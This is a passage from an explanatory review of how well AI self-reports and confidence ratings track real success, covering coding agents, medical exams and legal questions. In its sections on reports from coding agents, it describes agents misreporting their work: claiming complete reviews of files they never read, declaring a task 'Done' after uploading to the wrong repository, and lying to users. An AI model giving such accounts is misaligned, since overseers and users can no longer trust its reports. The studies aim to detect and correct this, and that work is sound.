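Seeing the finished code didn't help the agents tell good work from bad. They did slightly better with only the task description and the existing code, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one case where the code failed, the agent saw a small, sensible-looking addition to a search feature and put the chance of success at 85%. An agent told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program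 would drop the new field, and put the chance at 25%.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models but roughly doubled the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code alike, so a simple correction of the original estimates worked better. For the other two models, it seemed to add new information, although the sample was too small to be sure.

Agreement between models did not mean their predictions were reliable either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

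### Reports on finished work

After an agent finishes a task, its account of what it did matters more than its confidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such accounts with the agents' logs. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit or a check on whether software was ready for release, and to state how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window, so each model could have read them all. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

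By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. The table shows six of the models.

| | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review, among incomplete runs | Did not mention the gap, among incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
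| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

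These rates come from demanding reviews and may not apply to other work. Smyth and colleagues designed the file sets to be large and scattered, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

Reports from real projects are often wrong too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents had given developers and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate may be different in company projects.

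Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though many of these accompanied real progress. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the requested change never arrived. Resolving such a problem took the user 4.3 further messages on average, and the agent spent a median of 5.6 minutes responding and running tools.

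Developers' own figures look much lower. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's blog, cites Anthropic's system card for a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work by Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' test, about 75% of Fable 5's reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The two evaluations differ in what the model has to notice. When a software test fails, the log contains an error message that the model can report, but no such message appears when the agent never opens a file.

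OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says the model tends more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this misbehaviour sometimes included lying to users, but the highest rate in the card was only about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. That figure is a share of all tasks, including those where the model had nothing to hide, so it doesn't conflict with a high rate among incomplete reviews.

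Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to have completed their work. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on impossible tasks and rewarded it for honestly admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. These were ordinary final reports, so the result doesn't show whether a separate confession would have revealed the gaps.

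### What a self-report adds to tests and logs

When a log records the fact in question, the operator should read the log. In Smyth and colleagues' test, the agents admitted to only a fifth of the incomplete reviews, and at most 37% of the reports without an admission described a complete review. A short program can identify every unread file by searching the tool output.

However, a log or test often exposes an error only when there is a claim to compare it with. The 225 passing tests showed that the merged code worked, but not where it had gone. The agent had reported that the requested change was done, and comparing that claim with the upload record exposed the error. Yang and colleagues built a detector to make such comparisons systematically. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to split a report into separate claims and check each against the log, guided by the kinds of error found in the earlier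 cases. The detector caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When simply asked to find such claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers warn that their own labels and the detector may share some errors.

An agent can make such checks easier by stating which version it tested, under what conditions, and what it hasn't checked. One agent in the study tested a plugin only with a simulated client and told the user it should start normally, but the plugin froze. A better report would have given the test result and said that nobody had tried the plugin in the real program. Yang and colleagues caution against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then leave out real progress or hedge everything. They propose comparing overstated, accurate and overcautious reports on the same work,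 but have not yet tested this.

Tests also change how much confidence an agent needs before it starts. Suppose a test catches a share $d$ of failures before they do any harm, never rejects good work and costs nothing to run. An attempt is then worth taking when

$$p > \frac{(1-d)L}{(1-d)L+G}$$

When success gains 1 and failure loses 9, a test that catches 90% of failures lowers the probability of success needed to justify acting from 0.9 to 0.47. With the test, the model that stated a 0.95 probability of success and succeeded 80% of the time gains 0.62 on average instead of losing 1, although it is still just as overconfident.

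For an action that nobody can test beforehand or undo, such as a payment, $d$ is zero and the bar returns to 0.9. The agent's estimate of its chance of success then matters most, and it may be badly wrong. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, only about 20% of attempts succeeded when Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were close to 100%. An operator should require a person's approval for such actions unless the agent's high estimates have proved accurate on similar tasks.

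## Self-reports in medicine and law, and how people respond to them

Doctors sign prescriptions and lawyers sign court filings, so both are supposed to check a model's work before anyone acts on it. A self-report could help them decide what to check. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that a model's self-ratings may be far more reliable when it recalls a drug dose than when it recommends a treatment for a patient with several illnesses. They would let a system answer factual questions more freely and send questions that need reasoning to a person or a stronger model.

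This is an inference from general benchmarks, as none of the study's eight domains was medicine or law. Three other models sorted its 38 tasks by the kind of thinking they require, and agreed only moderately. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on recall and recognition tasks than on multi-step reasoning. But choosing a dose often takes reasoning too, since the right dose can depend on the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs. A single wrong dose can kill, so releasing the answers unchecked might not be safe even if the ratings had a higher AUROC on dosing questions.

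### Confidence on medical exam questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice, for a total of 1,965. For each question, each model had to divide 100% among the four options.

They did not report AUROCs, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. If the ratings on right answers have mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, those on wrong answers have $\mu_W$ and $\sigma_W$, and both follow a bell curve, then

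$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_R-\mu_W}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_W^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

| | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70.5% | 67.4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 64.4% | 59.0% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 84.5% | 83.3% | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63% | 59.5% | 53.6% | 0.57 |
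| Qwen2-7B | 46% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 0.47 |

Real ratings bunch at round numbers, so the last column is approximate. Still, these ratings would have made poor gates. Llama-3-70B had the widest gap between its ratings of right and wrong answers, at 5.9 points, but they varied so much that the two groups overlapped more than GPT-4o's did.

Less accurate models also tended to state higher confidence, with a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and confidence across models and specialties. A hospital that chose a model for its stated confidence would therefore tend to get a less accurate one.

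*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,000 questions of the kind medical students face, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered with an explanation and then, in response to a second prompt, rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
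| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The best models' stated confidence was fairly close to their accuracy, but a doctor can't tell from good calibration alone which answers to check. Boie and colleagues' main results don't include a measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

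The researchers suggest that a model which flags its own uncertainty accurately may be preferable to a more accurate one that makes confident mistakes. Suppose a doctor has time to check 100 of 1,000 answers. At GPT-5's accuracy, 89 of the 1,000 would be wrong. If its ratings carried no information, the doctor would find about 9 of these errors and 80 would remain. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, 114 would be wrong. To leave no more than 80 errors, its ratings would have to put at least 34 of them among the 100 answers the doctor checks, three times as many as random checks would find. The suggestion is plausible, but it depends on discrimination, which the calibration errors in the table don't measure.

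### Recall and clinical judgement

Boie and colleagues' results by specialty fit the idea that models are better judges of their recall than of their reasoning. The average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. The researchers think questions in social and preventive medicine may need more interpretation of context or have less clear-cut answers. But they didn't control for the difficulty or style of the questions, and with 100 questions per specialty, some of the difference is due to chance. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will often score three percentage points higher or lower on 100 questions.

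More direct evidence comes from *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which tried to improve the confidence models state when answering questions about medical images. On questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning, stated confidence did not meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones. The two models had only four and seven billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. Changing the prompt is unlikely to solve the problem for models of this size. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration on image questions, and that most other ways of asking for confidence did no better than a plain request. Sampling several answers and measuring how well they agreed worked better overall but took more computation.

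Outside medicine, Michael and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. The models were also overconfident when detecting hallucinations, so the problem extends beyond reasoning.

None of this tests the original suggestion. To do that, a researcher would have to give the same model dosing questions and treatment decisions of similar difficulty, then compare the AUROCs. Omar and colleagues, like Boie and colleagues, sorted their questions by specialty, and a specialty contains both kinds of question.

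Professional work can also be so hard for a model that the quality of its confidence ratings hardly matters. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025) had two 27-billion-parameter models judge reports of clinical trials against CONSORT, a checklist of what such reports should contain. Their calibration errors were 0.74 and 0.78. If those errors came from overconfidence, the models were right at most about a quarter of the time by the study's measure. The version with medical training performed better, but its confidence still needed correcting.

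*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found a similar limit with two open models. Both were strongly overconfident, and temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. But withholding the least certain answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model, so an operator can't count on this to make up for a model's lack of medical knowledge.

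Nearly all of these tests have a fixed list of possible answers. In practice, a patient's notes may be incomplete or contradictory, and there is no list of four treatments to choose from. According to the review *Large language models in healthcare*, only a minority of medical studies report calibration, and those that do often find confident errors.

### Confident errors about the law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three chatbots as the public uses them. They wrote 60 short cases on Indian contract law, with names and dates removed, and asked each chatbot for a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence rating from 1 to 10.

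| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Wrong verdicts with confidence 9 or 10 | 4 of 7 | 9 of 14 | 19 of 19 |

All of Meta AI's wrong verdicts had a confidence of 9 or 10, so a threshold of 9 would have released them all. In one case, a buyer had hired a third party to complete a transaction without giving the seller written notice. The law requires 30 days' notice, but Perplexity invented a seven-day period. In another case, Meta AI gave a confidence of 10 to its verdict on whether a 2018 amendment applied to older contracts, but the court had recalled the ruling on that point and the question remained unsettled.

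John and colleagues suspect that the chatbots fall back on older case law because there is so much more of it. Accuracy was lowest on the ten cases about the 2018 changes, but each chatbot got only one fewer right than on the previous ten, which were about damages and contract terms, so more cases are needed to support this explanation. The instruction to answer as a justice of the Supreme Court of India and give a definitive verdict may also have raised the ratings.

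In legal research, the right authority may not be among the ones a model has found. Demir (2026) tested whether models detect when it is missing in *Commit or Abstain?*. The questions came from CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. For each passage, the model must pick the holding (the legal point a cited case decided) that belongs there. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and made "none of these" the right answer.

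Choosing "none" is a simple self-report that the model has found no suitable authority. Demir compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with its product Jev. Decision models are also built on language models, but return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was there |
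|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks because it was more cautious, not because it was better at recognising a missing holding. Its probability of "none" had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for pplx-decider. With a different threshold, pplx-decider could have been more cautious too. The ordinary models ran at low reasoning settings, and Demir tried only one prompt for them, so they might do better with more reasoning or a different prompt.

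Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option. On the 3,720 test questions, this reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. Unnecessary reviews, in which the system sent a question to a person although the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 100 questions, requiring agreement therefore prevented 9.0 wrong citations but added 9.7 unnecessary reviews. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, a condition easily met when courts fine lawyers for false citations.

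The 12.7% understates the lawyer's workload, because Demir counts a question as correct if the system rightly reports that no holding fits, and a lawyer still has to look for another authority in those cases. Together with the unnecessary reviews, these cases make up at least a third of all questions. About 31% of the questions were designed to have no right holding, so the proportion in practice could be quite different.

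The improvement came from a second model's disagreement, not from Gemini's reports about its own answer. This result supports the sceptics' preference for outside evidence, at least for this task. The second model added only about 1% to the cost.

### What readers make of stated doubt

A doctor or lawyer who is shown a rating may ignore it or give it too much weight, unlike a program that compares it with a threshold. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well people can tell from a model's wording whether its answer is right. The 301 participants, all American and mostly without specialist knowledge, read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was correct.

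The models' confidence, computed from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants saw only an ordinary explanation of each answer and scored 0.59 to 0.60, so much of the models' information about their likely errors never reached them.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and began each one with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People trusted the answers less when the wording expressed more doubt. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long checklist in a structured self-report might likewise increase a reader's trust just by being long. To avoid this, a system could show the reader only the items that failed.

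Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's computed confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

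A specialist might know the answer or could look it up. Stated doubt should therefore help a cardiologist with a question about the heart more than it helps a patient. The experiment didn't test this, and it based the wording of doubt on a computed score rather than on self-reports. That score distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. If the wording had matched ratings like those in Omar and colleagues' study, readers would have trusted some right answers less and some wrong ones more, for little reason.

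Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues as evidence that stating uncertainty reduces overreliance on a model's answers. Less reliance is an improvement only if readers reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones, so a study has to measure the accuracy of readers' final decisions as well as their trust.

A model's own wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but the Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate either way, so their tone would not have helped a reader judge which answers to trust. A hospital that serves patients in several languages would need to test the wording in each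 one.

### Automation bias and too many warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it properly. A high confidence rating can make this worse by giving the reader a reason not to check. If a system gives too many warnings and most turn out to be false, people stop taking them seriously and miss the ones that matter.

In the worked example, 700 answers were right and 300 were wrong, and the rating flagged 100 of the right answers and 200 of the wrong ones. Suppose a doctor who sees no ratings checks a random half of the answers and catches every error in them. On average, the doctor finds 150 errors, and 150 remain.

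| | Answers checked | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings, half checked at random | 500 | 150 |
| All flagged answers checked, no others | 300 | 100 |
| Half of the flagged answers checked, no others | 150 | 200 |

If the doctor checks everything that the rating flags and nothing else, the rating saves both errors and work. But if a run of false warnings leads the doctor to check only half of the flagged answers, more errors remain than if there had been no ratings at all. In general, when the doctor checks a share $c$ of the flagged answers and trusts the rest, the number of remaining errors is

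$$300 - 200c$$

which is below 150 only if $c$ is above three quarters. The same rating can make the work safer or more dangerous depending on how its reader behaves.

Readers are probably more tempted to skip checks when a model is accurate, because a larger share of the warnings are false when errors are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the rating flagged the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, four in five warnings would be false. An operator setting the threshold therefore has to consider how many false warnings readers will tolerate before they stop checking, as well as the harm from errors and the work of reviewing answers.

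John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students, just over half of whom said they only sometimes cross-checked a chatbot's output. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The researchers suggest that students learn to check after being misled. But students who check more will also find more fabricated citations, so the survey can't establish which came first. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own behaviour, and self-reports are a weak guide to behaviour in people as well as in models.

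If seeing errors does make people more careful, an operator could deliberately mix known wrong answers with high confidence ratings into the cases that reviewers see. The operator could then measure how many the reviewers catch, to learn whether they are still reading the answers or only the ratings. The operator would have to remove the planted errors before they reached a patient or a court.

### Escalation by self-report in practice

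Boie and colleagues propose that a model's low confidence could trigger a human review, and Omar and colleagues also recommend human oversight, but neither study tested this. Demir's study comes closest. It used a benchmark to calculate which questions would have gone to a person, but no lawyer reviewed them. Steyvers and colleagues studied real readers, but with quiz questions and nothing at stake. None of these studies let a model's self-report decide which cases a professional reviewed in a working clinic or law firm, so their results can't show whether fewer patients or clients would come to harm.

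A trial would have to compare three groups of cases: one in which professionals see no ratings, one in which they see them, and one in which the system uses the ratings to choose what they review. Each group would need the same number of reviews, since otherwise an improvement might come just from extra checking. The main result would be the number of harmful errors left after review. The researchers should also count how often a reviewer changed a right answer to a wrong one, because a false warning can cause that.

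Such a trial would have to be large. If 3% of cases ended in a harmful error without ratings and 2% did with them, the trial would need about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each professional handled many cases, because one person's habits affect all of that person's cases. A smaller, quicker study could measure how often reviewers catch planted errors with and without ratings. It could show whether ratings change what reviewers do, but not whether they reduce harmful errors in real cases.
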